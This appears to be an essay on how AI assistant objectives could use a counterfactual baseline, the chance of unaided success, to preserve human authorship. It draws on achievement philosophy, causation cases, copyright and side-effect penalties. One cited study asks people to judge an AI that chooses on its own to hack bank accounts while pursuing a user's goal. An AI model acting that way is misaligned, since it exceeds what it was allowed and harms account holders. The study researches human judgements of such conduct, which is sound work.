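# Counterfactual baselines for objectives that preserve human authorship

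## What these objectives ask of an AI system

A counterfactual baseline describes what would have happened without an intervention and is used to judge that intervention. Several proposals for AI assistants build such a baseline into the system's objective, the rule or score that ranks its possible actions. The assistant then chooses its actions by comparing what a person does with its help to what that person would have done alone. One reason to want this is to preserve the person's authorship, which means that their own effort, skill and choices brought about the result.

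Suppose an undergraduate has a week to prove that the reciprocals of the primes, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 and so on, add up to more than any finite number. This is a hard exercise for her, but the AI assistant on her laptop could print a correct proof in seconds. If the assistant's objective counts only correct proofs handed in, printing the proof is the fastest and surest way to meet it, for every student and every exercise. She would then hand in a correct proof that she didn't work out herself.

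Language models already tend to give answers instead of asking questions. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) traces this tendency to two sources. The text that models learn from consists largely of questions followed by answers, and later training on single replies rewards immediate helpfulness, so it penalizes questions whose value becomes clear only several turns later.

### Achievement, and the gaps that automation opens

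The proof is the same whoever found it, so whatever the student has lost must lie in how the proof came about. Philosophers discuss this in terms of achievement, and the standard account is Gwen Bradford's. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult process that a person carries out competently and that ends in a product. Her stock example is Mount Everest. A helicopter passenger can reach the same summit as a climber, but hardly anyone would call the flight an achievement.

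Difficulty depends on the person. Tying shoelaces, which is easy for most people, is a real achievement for a man with one arm. The competence condition excludes someone who reaches a goal while badly confused about what they are doing. Bradford rejects replacing competence with a requirement that the process would also have produced the product in similar circumstances ("nearby possible worlds"). The development of penicillin owed a good deal to luck, as does winning a race against many skilled runners, yet both are to the achiever's credit. A student who had a one in ten chance of finding the proof, and finds it, has therefore achieved something.

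John Danaher and Sven Nyholm carried this account into the workplace. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, start from the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that he could no longer be at the top even as the best human player. They assess an achievement by four variables:

- the value of the output
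- the person's causal contribution, which must be significant and sufficiently free of luck
- the cost of the person's commitment, in effort, time, attention or stress
- how voluntary the person's actions were.

They argue that automation tends to lower the first three by moving people to less valuable tasks, reducing what they must put in, and weakening the causal connection between their activity and the output. An "achievement gap" arises when a valuable output is still produced but the people involved can no longer claim it as theirs.

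The gap can appear even when people keep their jobs. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish supervising a machine from following its orders, a distinction that also applies to the student. She keeps most of the achievement if she devises the strategy and the assistant checks her algebra. But if the assistant lays out the strategy and she fills in the inequalities, the proof is mostly the assistant's, even though she is busy all evening.

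They also consider the reply that effort saved on one task may go into another, since the student might spend the rest of her week on a harder theorem. They answer that extra effort adds to an achievement only if it goes into something worth doing and the difficulty is not arbitrary. This also limits what an assistant can accomplish by withholding help. Hiding the student's lecture notes, for example, would make her week harder without making her proof a greater achievement.

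Karlan takes a more sceptical view in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks a machine's superior performance does not reduce the value of playing Go, just as a fighter jet's speed takes nothing away from the fastest sprinter. He sees the danger in particular domains where machines displace people from achieving valuable things at all, and he expects the harm to be worst in unequal societies. Karlan seems right that the mere existence of a better performer does no harm. The student loses something when software shows her the proof of her theorem before she has tried, but not merely because the software can prove it. An objective that protects authorship must therefore govern how the assistant uses its ability, and the objective's designer needs some way to distinguish helping from taking over.

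### Baselines and the unaided success rate

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "without the assistant, she would have found the proof by Friday." The baseline is the imagined or measured situation without the assistant's help, which is compared with the actual situation. Baselines are already familiar in AI safety. For example, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) notes in its survey of related work that *impact measures* keep an AI system cautious by penalising it for departing from a baseline.

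The unaided success rate, p, quantifies the counterfactual as the probability that a person reaches a given result without the assistant. If the student would find the proof in nine out of ten such weeks, p = 0.9. The rate depends on both the person and the result, so the same student might have p = 0.9 for a proof by the end of term and p = 0.1 for a proof by tonight.

Researchers can measure p directly when the "person" is a program that they can run repeatedly. Macina and colleagues, who train AI tutors on a simulated student, let the student attempt a problem 16 times before any tutoring and record the share of correct answers. Such a rate, measured once before the assistant acts and never updated, is a frozen baseline.

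The assistant ought to avoid handover, which means supplying the solution, or so much of it that what remains is trivial. Suppose it tells the student to assume that the sum is finite, to pick a prime beyond which the remaining terms add up to less than one half, and to count the whole numbers up to N with and without a prime factor beyond that point. Although the assistant has not written the proof, it has left her only a few lines of arithmetic.

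### Four forms of objective

Let q be the student's success rate with the assistant's help or, in some designs, after it. A designer can then put p into an objective in at least four ways:

- Permission rule: help only if p < t
- Authorship penalty: score for helping = v − λ(1 − p)
- Gain reward: reward = q − p
- Floor constraint: q ≥ p

Under a permission rule, the assistant may help only where the person would not have succeeded alone. Since p is a probability, the designer has to choose a threshold t, say 0.5. Rehabilitation robotics already uses a version of this rule. A robot that helps a stroke patient practise arm movements could do all the moving, but *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* recommends that it assist only when the patient cannot actively complete the task. Engineers call this assist-as-needed control. According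 to a paper on arm rehabilitation robots by Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), the robot usually starts helping when performance falls below an acceptable level.

Language models do not follow such a rule by default. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a small language model play a student and solve each problem alone. A larger model, acting as the teacher, then read the attempt a few words at a time and could interrupt once. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems that the student had solved correctly. When the teacher models instead saw the whole attempt and whether its answer was right before deciding, they intervened in fewer than 3% of the cases where the student had succeeded. The models came close to a permission rule when they knew the counterfactual, which here was how the student did without help. An assistant in ordinary use does not have that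 information.

An authorship penalty marks down results that the person would not have reached alone. In the formula, v is the value of the help apart from authorship (a correct proof, hours saved) and λ is the weight of the penalty. A chess program by Kenneth Regan, described in Time, makes a similar comparison. It calculates how likely a player of a given skill was to find the moves actually played, judged against the recommendations of chess engines. Regan flags a game when its score passes a threshold. An improbable result in chess only prompts an investigation, whereas an authorship penalty directly marks down the result for being improbable.

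A gain reward is based on the difference between a person's performance with or after help (q) and the baseline (p). Macina and colleagues divide a positive difference by the room for improvement, which gives (q − p)/(1 − p). The tutor therefore receives 0.5 whether a student rises from 0.9 to 0.95 or from 0.1 to 0.55. The reward also depends on when q is measured. If the student still has the assistant's proof in front of her, q is 1 and the assistant receives the full reward for handing it over. If she faces a fresh problem without the assistant, the reward measures what she has learned, regardless of who wrote the first proof.

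The floor constraint, the least demanding of the four, requires the outcome to be no worse than if the person had acted without the assistant. It comes from a definition of harm under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. Richens and colleagues, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), measure harm more generally, against a chosen default action, which can be something other than doing nothing.

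The condition q ≥ p compares averages, so it can hold even when the assistant makes some students worse off. Suppose that 50 of 100 students would have found the proof alone, and that 60 find it with the assistant, including only 40 of the original 50. The average has risen, but ten students have lost a proof they would have found. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count such losses in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. Their systems narrow the possible answers to a shortlist and require an expert to choose from it, so an expert who knew the right answer fails if the shortlist omits it. Using predictions from two studies with human subjects, they found a trade-off between average accuracy and this kind of harm.

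*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar case-by-case floor. The person first proposes a set of answers H, and the AI returns a set C. To protect the person's correct judgments, the probability that the truth is missing from C, given that it was in H, must not exceed a small number ε. To ensure help with mistaken judgments, the paper adds a second requirement, complementarity, under which C must contain the truth with probability at least 1 − δ when it was missing from H. Neither these requirements nor the plain floor constraint limits how much of the work the AI does. An assistant that writes the student's proof for them raises q to 1 and so satisfies q ≥ p for every student.

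### One counterfactual, opposite instructions

The permission rule and the authorship penalty both depend directly on p, but in opposite directions. As an example, two students have the same exercise, with the threshold t at 0.5, the value of help v at 0.5 and the weight λ at 1.

| | Student with p = 0.9 | Student with p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | withhold help, since 0.9 > 0.5 | help, since 0.1 < 0.5 |
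| Authorship penalty | help, since 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 | withhold help, since 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 |

Each row rests on a sound intuition. The student at 0.9 would very probably have found the proof on her own, so help takes that achievement from her. The student at 0.1 would very probably not have found it, so if the assistant supplies it, the result is hardly hers.

A designer who shares both intuitions might impose both rules, allowing help only when p < t and p > 1 − v/λ. With the numbers above, p would have to be both below and above 0.5, so no student qualifies. Raising t to 0.6 admits students between 0.5 and 0.6. If one treats the counterfactual as a yes or no, the combination forbids all help, because either the student would have found the proof and the permission rule bars the help, or she would not have and the penalty applies to the result. Looser settings let the assistant help more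 students, but only by including those who would probably have succeeded without it or those who would probably have failed.

The table holds v fixed, which assumes that help is worth the same to both students. If help only improves the chance of success, a complete handover is worth 1 − p, and the score with the authorship penalty becomes (1 − λ)(1 − p), whose sign doesn't depend on p. The assistant should then help everyone if λ is below 1 and nobody if λ is above 1. The penalty leads it to help some students and not others only if help has some other value, such as saving time.

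### Why designers reach for a counterfactual

Despite these troubles the idea has a good deal in its favour. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the underlying worry in the 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*: help can be so strong that it removes the link between a desirable outcome and a person's own choices. In his example a powerful AI predicts that someone will earn $999,750, wants them to have at least a million, and hands over $250. By one count the person made 99.975% of the money. But had they done nothing, the AI would have supplied the whole million, so their work made no difference to whether they got it. An AI that gave everyone a flat million and then stood back would give far more and leave each earned dollar a real addition. The size of the help is a poor guide to how much it takes over, and one has to ask what would have happened otherwise. (Yudkowsky varies the person's effort and keeps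 the AI in place, whereas p describes the person with no AI at all.)

The main alternative to a counterfactual baseline is a list of good and bad conduct. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, scores six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, deferring important decisions and encouraging learning. Such lists are easy to inspect, but they sort acts by type, and the same act can help one person and take over another's work. For example, the hint "Assume the sum is finite, then count" adds little for a student who had nearly found the proof, but supplies most of the proof to one who had no idea how to begin. A rule about hints has to treat both cases alike. Comparing the result with what each student would have done alone distinguishes them, without anyone having to specify in advance which sentences an assistant may say.

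The counterfactual comparison also works across different activities, such as a stroke patient's reach and a chess player's move. *Offloading Score* (2026) applies it to programming, replacing each AI-assisted step with the steps a person might have taken without AI. Even where the counterfactual does not match authorship, it may still be a useful approximation.

Three difficulties affect whether a counterfactual baseline can be used in an AI system's objective. First, the designer has to choose which world without the AI to compare with, since a student without the assistant might have a textbook, a friend or a different assistant. Second, it is doubtful that anyone can know what a particular student would have done this week without help, because once she has had help, nobody can observe her week without it. Third, the assistant changes the baseline by which it is judged. *Robotic Technologies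 for Hand Recovery After Stroke* describes a similar effect, called slacking, in which stroke patients reduce their own effort when a robot overtly guides them.

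## Thought experiments on help, ability and credit

Suppose a designer has overcome all three difficulties and knows p exactly for every student and every exercise. Using p still protects authorship only if authorship depends on what a person would have done alone. Being able to succeed without help might be necessary for authorship, so that nobody is the author of a result they could not have reached alone. Or it might be sufficient, so that anyone who would have reached the result alone is its author, however it came about. An authorship penalty relies on both ideas, because it deducts λ(1 − p) regardless of who did the work.

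Five imagined cases test these ideas. They all use the exercise about the reciprocals of the primes and vary who does what.

### Copying by the able and hard work after a hint

One student could do the exercise herself with probability p = 0.95. She has other plans for the week, so she asks the assistant for a proof and copies it out. Under the counterfactual test the proof is hers, because she would almost certainly have found one. Most people would disagree, since her ability played no part in producing what she handed in.

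Philosophers of causation call this structure pre-emption: one cause produces an effect and so prevents a backup cause from producing it. Kment (2010), in *Causation*, illustrates it with Susie and Billy, who both plan to smash a bottle with bricks. Susie arrives first and throws, so Billy keeps his brick. Her throw broke the bottle, although the bottle would have broken without it. In the student's case, the assistant is in Susie's position and the student's ability is in Billy's, so the student is not the author of the proof, just as Billy did not break the bottle.

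Working hard alongside the copying does not earn credit for the proof. In *Succeeding Competently*, von Kriegstein (2019) imagines Oliver, whose company is on course to make him a millionaire by 24. A new government bans the business, but his uncle dies and Oliver inherits the money. He pursued his goal competently and reached it, but his pursuit didn't cause his success. A student who works well for six days and copies the assistant's proof on the seventh is in the same position, even if her own draft was a day from completion.

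Another student has no idea how to begin, and her p is 0.02. The assistant tells her only to count the whole numbers up to N that have no large prime factor. She then spends five days on estimates that fail before she has a complete proof. By the counterfactual test, the proof isn't hers. Most people would say it is, perhaps with a line of thanks for the hint. The test takes into account that she needed help, but not how much she did after getting it.

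*The Cake Theory of Credit* describes a similar case. Aino, on her first visit to Tokyo, has promised to meet a friend at Shibuya station at noon. She leaves plenty of time because she knows the metro network is complicated. She can't work out the route from the station maps, so she asks more than ten local people along the way. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio think she deserves as much credit for keeping her promise as if she had walked there with a map. They use the case against what they call the cake theory, which treats credit as a limited quantity, so that any credit given to other people or to circumstances leaves less for her.

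The example is persuasive partly because the chosen result is keeping the promise, which took planning and persistence from Aino herself. She would have a weaker claim to have found her own way through the Tokyo metro. Likewise, the student with the hint proved the theorem but did not think of the opening idea. A designer who wants to protect authorship therefore has to specify which result the person should be the author of.

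The designer also needs to know how much work a hint leaves the student. The probability p doesn't show this, because it is 0.02 whether the assistant then gives one line or the whole proof. The student's chance of success after the hint is more informative, but it could be high either because she is good or because the hint gave everything away. Comparing her with a beginner who gets the same hint would help to separate these cases. If the beginner would also finish the proof, the hint gave everything away.

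An authorship penalty gives the wrong result for both students. With λ = 1, it deducts 0.05 for giving the able student a complete proof and 0.98 for giving one line to the student who can't begin. A permission rule does better with the able student because it withholds the proof from her. It allows help for the other student but sets no limit on that help, so it also allows handing over the complete proof.

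### Helpers in reserve

The best-known cases of an idle helper come from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. A man called Black wants Jones to do something. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will force the decision if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never acts. Frankfurt argued that Jones is fully responsible although he could not have done otherwise, because Black's presence plays no part in explaining what Jones did.

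Suppose an assistant takes Black's place. It watches the student's draft and will complete the proof if she has not finished by Friday morning. She finishes on Thursday, and the assistant writes nothing. Most people would call the proof entirely hers. She passes the test that p expresses, because she would still have finished without the assistant. But she gets no credit under a test based on what her work changed, because there would still have been a proof by Friday without it.

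Robert Kane and David Widerker objected to Frankfurt's argument on the grounds that Black needs some sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, the story assumes determinism, which many of Frankfurt's opponents reject. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise. The student's case avoids this objection because the assistant doesn't need to predict anything and can wait until Friday.

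A defender of the counterfactual test could reply that the credited result is "her finding a proof", which did depend on her work. That is true, but this description already includes the authorship the test was supposed to detect.

Yudkowsky's example of an AI that tops up earnings to a million dollars has the same structure. Someone who earns the full million has earned all of it, but would have had the same total without working. A designer may want to protect both the earning and the difference it makes, but an objective that protects one can fail to protect the other. Karlan draws a similar distinction about Go. He places nearly all the value of a champion's achievement in the games played and very little in being the best, which is all that an unbeatable machine takes away.

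Suppose instead that the assistant acts and a different helper is in reserve. The student can't do the exercise, so the assistant on her laptop prints a proof. If it had refused, another assistant on her phone would have printed one. If the baseline removes only the laptop's assistant, she hands in a correct proof either way. The gain reward is then zero, the floor constraint is not violated, and the authorship penalty is zero because p, measured while she still has the phone, is 1. Yet the laptop's assistant took over her work as completely as if no other assistant existed. This is another case of pre-emption, with the phone's assistant in Billy's position. The designer of the phone's assistant could make the same calculation, so two assistants could each do students' work for them and each be measured as having no effect.

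In overdetermination, unlike pre-emption, both causes run to completion. In Kment's example, two bricks hit the bottle together, each hard enough to shatter it. Similarly, suppose both assistants print the same proof at the same moment and the student reads both, so that neither assistant's copy was needed given the other's. Kment finds it natural to count both bricks as causes, but notes that some philosophers, including David Lewis, would count neither. The argument doesn't depend on this case, since pre-emption already shows that an effect can fail to depend on its cause.

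Replacing yes-or-no counterfactuals with probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Kment takes an example from Jonathan Schaffer in which Merlin casts a spell to turn the prince and the king into frogs, and Morgana casts one on the prince and the queen. Each spell has an independent 50% chance of working, so the prince's chance of becoming a frog is 75%. At midnight the prince and the king change and the queen does not, so only Merlin's spell worked. But each spell had raised the prince's risk from 50% to 75%. Two hints could likewise each raise a student's chance of success by 25 percentage points although she used only one of them. A gain reward based on q − p would reward both hints.

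Kment concludes that difference-making is a useful test for causal claims but isn't what makes them true. On that view, an unaided success rate can be evidence about authorship, but designers should expect it to mislead whenever there is a backup.

### Two indispensable partners

The remaining case has no backup. The student knows how to bound the number of integers with only small prime factors, and the assistant, which is limited this time, can supply only the idea of counting them. Neither would have found the proof alone, so neither is an author on the counterfactual test. Yet most people would call them joint authors, or would readily do so if the assistant were a fellow student.

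"But for" credit gives each party credit for the share of the result that would be lost without them. Without the student there would be no proof, so she gets 100%. The assistant also gets 100% for the same reason, so the credit for one proof adds up to 200%.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit so that the shares always add up to the total. Each party's share, its Shapley value, is the amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Here, whichever of the student and the assistant joins first adds 0 and the other then adds 1, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

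The calculation also works with probabilities. Suppose the assistant can always produce a proof alone, and the student can do so with probability p. If she joins first, she adds p and the assistant adds 1 − p. If she joins second, she adds nothing and the assistant adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives her a Shapley value of p/2 and the assistant 1 − p/2.

| What each could do alone | "But for" credit: student, assistant | Sum | Shapley value: student, assistant |
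|---|---|---|---|
| Neither could succeed | 100%, 100% | 200% | 50%, 50% |
| Either would succeed | 0%, 0% | 0% | 50%, 50% |
| Assistant would succeed; student has p = 0.1 | 0%, 90% | 90% | 5%, 95% |
| Assistant would succeed; student has p = 0.9 | 0%, 10% | 10% | 45%, 55% |

Shapley's method fixes the arithmetic, but it still gets authorship wrong when its inputs are what the parties could have done. The able student who copied everything, with p = 0.95, gets 47.5% of the credit, while a student with p = 0.1 who wrote every line without the assistant's help gets 5%.

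Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio would also question whether credit must sum to 100%. In another of their examples, Olos meets a man with methanol poisoning, which ethanol can treat. Olos gives him all the ethanol he is carrying, knows it isn't enough, and runs for help. Ounas then arrives and does the same. Neither finds help, but the two small doses together cure the man. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio hold that Olos deserves no less credit than if his flask alone had held enough. If they are right, a total of 200% is a problem only for things that come in a fixed amount. Prize money comes in a fixed amount, and a Shapley value is a reasonable way to split it, but two people can each be fully an author of the same proof.

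### Contribution, control and luck

The verdicts in these cases suggest a rival account, in which authorship depends on what a person actually contributed and how far they controlled the result. The student who copied contributed nothing, and the student with the hint did most of the work. The student with the idle assistant did all of it, so the assistant's presence doesn't affect authorship. Danaher and Nyholm's requirement of a significant causal contribution is one version of this account.

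But contribution alone is too generous a test for credit, so ability matters too. Imagine that a student writes down mathematical symbols at random and they happen to form a correct proof. She contributed every symbol, but the proof is luck. Or imagine that an archer is startled as she releases the string. The arrow flies off at the wrong angle, but a gust of wind carries it to the target. The philosopher Ernest Sosa excludes such cases by requiring that a performance reach its goal, be competent, and succeed because it was competent.

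John Greco, another philosopher in this tradition, treats an achievement as a success that comes from ability. According to von Kriegstein, Greco defines an ability as a high rate of success across similar possible situations, within the conditions that suit the ability. That is close to a definition of p, so someone who favours a counterfactual baseline could argue that the unaided success rate separates skill from luck and that authorship requires it.

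Von Kriegstein replies with the example of a baseball pitcher, Ricky, who has a poor record under pressure and a dreadful one against the batter he is facing, so everybody expects him to fail. He throws three well-placed curveballs and strikes the batter out. This is an achievement, although he would have failed in most similar situations. In von Kriegstein's view, Ricky has to act in a way that makes success likely, which he does by throwing those curveballs, but he doesn't have to have been likely to succeed beforehand.

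The same distinction applies to the proof. A student may have had only a one in ten chance of trying the right opening, but if she tried it and estimated each term correctly, her steps made a correct proof very likely. Writing symbols at random is very unlikely to produce one, whoever does it. The useful probability is therefore the chance of success given the steps she took, which a teacher or an assistant can partly judge from her drafts. By contrast, p averages over the other things she might have done that week.

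Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio support this with the example of Halti, who saves a drowning child by throwing a lifebuoy. Her depth perception fails about half the time in damp air like that beside the river, but on this occasion it happens to work, and she throws well. They see no reason to give her less credit than a rescuer with reliable eyesight.

Von Kriegstein's condition needs a further restriction before a designer can apply it to work done with an AI system. If an assistant will correct every mistake, almost anything the student writes makes a correct proof likely. Von Kriegstein runs into a similar problem with Oliver. If the ban on the business also makes the uncle's death very likely, wealth stays likely throughout, but Oliver still hasn't achieved it. So the success has to come through the person's own actions, and philosophers have found it hard to define "through". But an assistant's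 designer can often use a cruder test, because the conversation log records who supplied each step.

### How people assign causality and credit

Philosophers' judgements about such cases may not be widely shared, and psychologists have tested some of them. *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) distinguishes how critical a team member seems beforehand from how pivotal their contribution proves to be. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a team won if players A and B both succeeded and at least one of C and D did. Participants gave C more responsibility for a win when D failed, which made C's success pivotal, than when D also succeeded. So people do consider counterfactuals when they give credit. But D played and succeeded in the comparison case, so the experiment tested overdetermination and doesn't show that an idle substitute would have reduced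 C's credit.

Judgements made beforehand followed a different pattern. If A's teammate has a 50% chance of success, A is equally likely to decide the outcome whether the team needs both players to succeed or only one. Yet participants judged A more critical when the team needed both. Across the experiments, the model that best matched their answers included the probability that a player would be pivotal for a win, but not the probability of being pivotal for a loss.

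When an assistant that always succeeds is paired with a student who succeeds with probability p, the probability that the pair will need the assistant in order to succeed is 1 − p. An authorship penalty multiplies this same quantity by λ. The penalty therefore corresponds to people's familiar sense of how much a team needs its helper, judged before anyone has started. It is a poor guide once the work is finished, when people also know who did what.

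In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read one version of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. They rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 as causes of the losses, and rated how likely the losses would have been without each of them. Slightly more than 50 people read each version.

In one version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking, and the AI complied. Participants rated the user at 82.0 as a cause and the AI at 62.2, although their counterfactual ratings for the two did not differ significantly. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the user at 50.9 and the AI at 79.5. Their counterfactual ratings were also higher for the AI, so either counterfactuals or control could explain the difference. Only the version with explicit orders separates the two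 explanations, and its results favour the one based on who controlled the goal and the means.

The ratings for that version add up to 144, so participants didn't keep their answers to a fixed sum. This doesn't prove that people reject the cake theory, because separate scales allow such a total. Other results fit the theory better. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants assigned less causal responsibility to the user but no less to the AI.

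After the researchers swapped the roles of the human and the AI, they also found that participants consistently rated the human as more of a cause, even where both did the same thing. These findings concern a crime, and people may judge credit for good results differently. If the tendency carries over, people who share work with an AI could receive more credit than their contribution alone would earn.

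### The copyright test

The second part of the US Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, explains how the Office decides whether the user of an AI system is legally an author. Copyright requires a human author, a rule that a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed two months later. For works made with AI, the Office asks how far a human controlled the expression, meaning the particular words, shapes or sounds. It concluded that prompts alone do not give enough control with the technology then generally available. A person can still have copyright in their own material that remains visible in the output, in creative changes to the output, and in a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated parts.

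The US Copyright Office doesn't consider what the person could have made alone. In 2023 it refused to register Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* because he would not exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim. Allen had worked hard on the picture, entering at least 624 prompts, and it would not exist without him. The Office would also have refused the same claim from a painter who could have made the whole image by hand. But in January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image composed of AI-generated parts, for the human selection and arrangement of those parts.

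Copyright law also treats copying and spare authors the way the thought experiments suggest. Someone who copies a text can't defend herself by showing that she could have written it herself. If two people independently write identical poems, each is an author. The judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that someone who had never known Keats's *Ode on a Grecian Urn* and composed it anew would be its author.

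But copyright protects only expression, not ideas, so the test could settle who wrote the text of a proof but not who discovered the argument. A student who had the decisive idea and let the assistant write it up might own no copyright in the text and still have solved the problem.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most prominent case of joint discovery so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's AI model, Claude, and released on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day.

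Alpöge says he chose the direction. In a note quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), he describes combining two ideas from a simplified "toy" setting and guiding the work to the right analogous situation, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge was adapting a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov that relies on a calculus technique unavailable for whole numbers. He found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The only source for this division of labour is Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude.

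It is unclear whether Alpöge would have reached the proof alone. He writes that as a student he planned to take on the problem "in decades". His chance of proving it unaided by November 2026 was presumably close to zero, and nobody knows what it was by 2050. A rival draft casts doubt on Hot Air's inference that no human could have done it unaided. The draft is by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a completely different approach. According to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, his former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, thinks the incomplete proof is credible and has no major gaps.

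Masullo is also a possible backup cause. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he had shared his work with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. If his draft holds up, a proof would have appeared before long anyway. Under a strict "but for" test, Alpöge and Claude would then have contributed only the time they saved, but that would be an odd reason to deny that they proved the theorem.

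Claude may not have been able to do it alone either. In August 2026 Anthropic described a request that Claude could not fully answer, because a full answer required a proof of the hypothesis itself. Claude instead found and wrote up a related result, which Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined. Whoever made the request was indispensable to that result, but asking for something is a weak claim to authorship, and Anthropic calls the work Claude's. In November, by his account, Alpöge did much more than ask.

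Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians regard the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could have made alone. If neither the person nor the machine could have produced this proof alone, each gets 100% of the credit on a "but for" test, and the total is at least 200%. Each earlier contribution that the proof needed raises the total further. Stepanov's argument is one candidate. Another is a result on the "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on October 6. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, on the blog thezvi, notes that Alpöge's own timeline begins with that result.

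The people who gave the credit made no such calculation. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a statement in which the Lean communities refer to "Alpöge's proof" and congratulate him alone "on this achievement". The mathematician Steven Strogatz, whom Off the Kuff also quotes, compares him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Both descriptions fit an account based on control, since the jockey chooses the course but could never run it at that speed. They also fit the preference for humans that Carro and Lagnado found, and we can't tell from this case which one explains the credit.

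Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its discoverer did not fully understand. Alpöge concedes that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, Hindustan Times reports, and he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. How much this detracts from his achievement depends on what his task was. Von Kriegstein discusses Bradford's example of Rudy, a driver who believes that AA batteries power his car. Bradford thinks Rudy would drive more competently if he knew how the engine worked. Von Kriegstein disagrees, because nothing Rudy has to do on the road requires that knowledge. Similarly, if Alpöge's task was to steer the search to a correct proof, he can have done it competently without fully understanding the proof, but if it was to understand why the hypothesis is true, he has by his own account not finished.

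## Which world without the AI: the choice of baseline

The student's chance of finding her proof without the assistant depends on what replaces the assistant. She might have no AI at all, or she might use another company's model. Anyone who defines an objective using p has to make this choice, because "without the AI" can describe several different worlds.

### Five comparisons for one hint

It is Wednesday evening, and the student has until Friday to finish the exercise about the primes. The assistant gave her a useful hint on Monday. A second hint now would raise her chance of finishing to 0.9. The table compares that figure with her chance in five worlds without the AI. The probabilities are invented, and the permission rule's threshold is 0.5.

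| World without the AI | Chance of a proof | Permission rule | Gain reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student as she was on Monday morning | 0.05 | help | 0.85 |
| The assistant was never switched on | 0.2 | help | 0.7 |
| The assistant stops now | 0.6 | withhold help | 0.3 |
| The assistant is present but leaves every decision to her | 0.1 | help | 0.8 |
| She uses a search engine instead | 0.95 | withhold help | −0.05 |

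The first row is a frozen baseline, her success rate if she had tried the exercise on Monday with what she knew then. The second figure is higher because she would still have had a week to work and a lecture on Tuesday if the assistant had never been switched on. The third is higher still because she keeps the benefit of Monday's hint. The fourth is low because a student who expects help may put off starting, although an idle assistant might also encourage her. In the last row she has a search engine, and proofs of this theorem are easy to find online. Her success rate might be 0.7 with help from a friend who took the course last year, and 1 with help from a rival AI.

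All these probabilities can be correct at once, yet the permission rule allows the hint in three rows and forbids it in two, and the floor constraint holds in every row except the last. A high baseline also doesn't mean she would have come up with the proof herself, since a student with a search engine would probably copy one.

### Baselines in research on side effects

AI safety researchers studied this choice in the late 2010s, when they were working on side effects, the unwanted changes that an AI system makes on the way to its goal. A robot crossing a room may break a vase, for example. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the world, and the designer then needs a baseline from which to measure change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

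r − β · d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s has moved from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines for an agent, meaning an AI system that acts, at step t:

- Starting state (s₀): the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction (sₜ⁽⁰⁾): the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start.
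- Stepwise inaction (sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾): the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

The stepwise baseline comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted it when they revised their paper.

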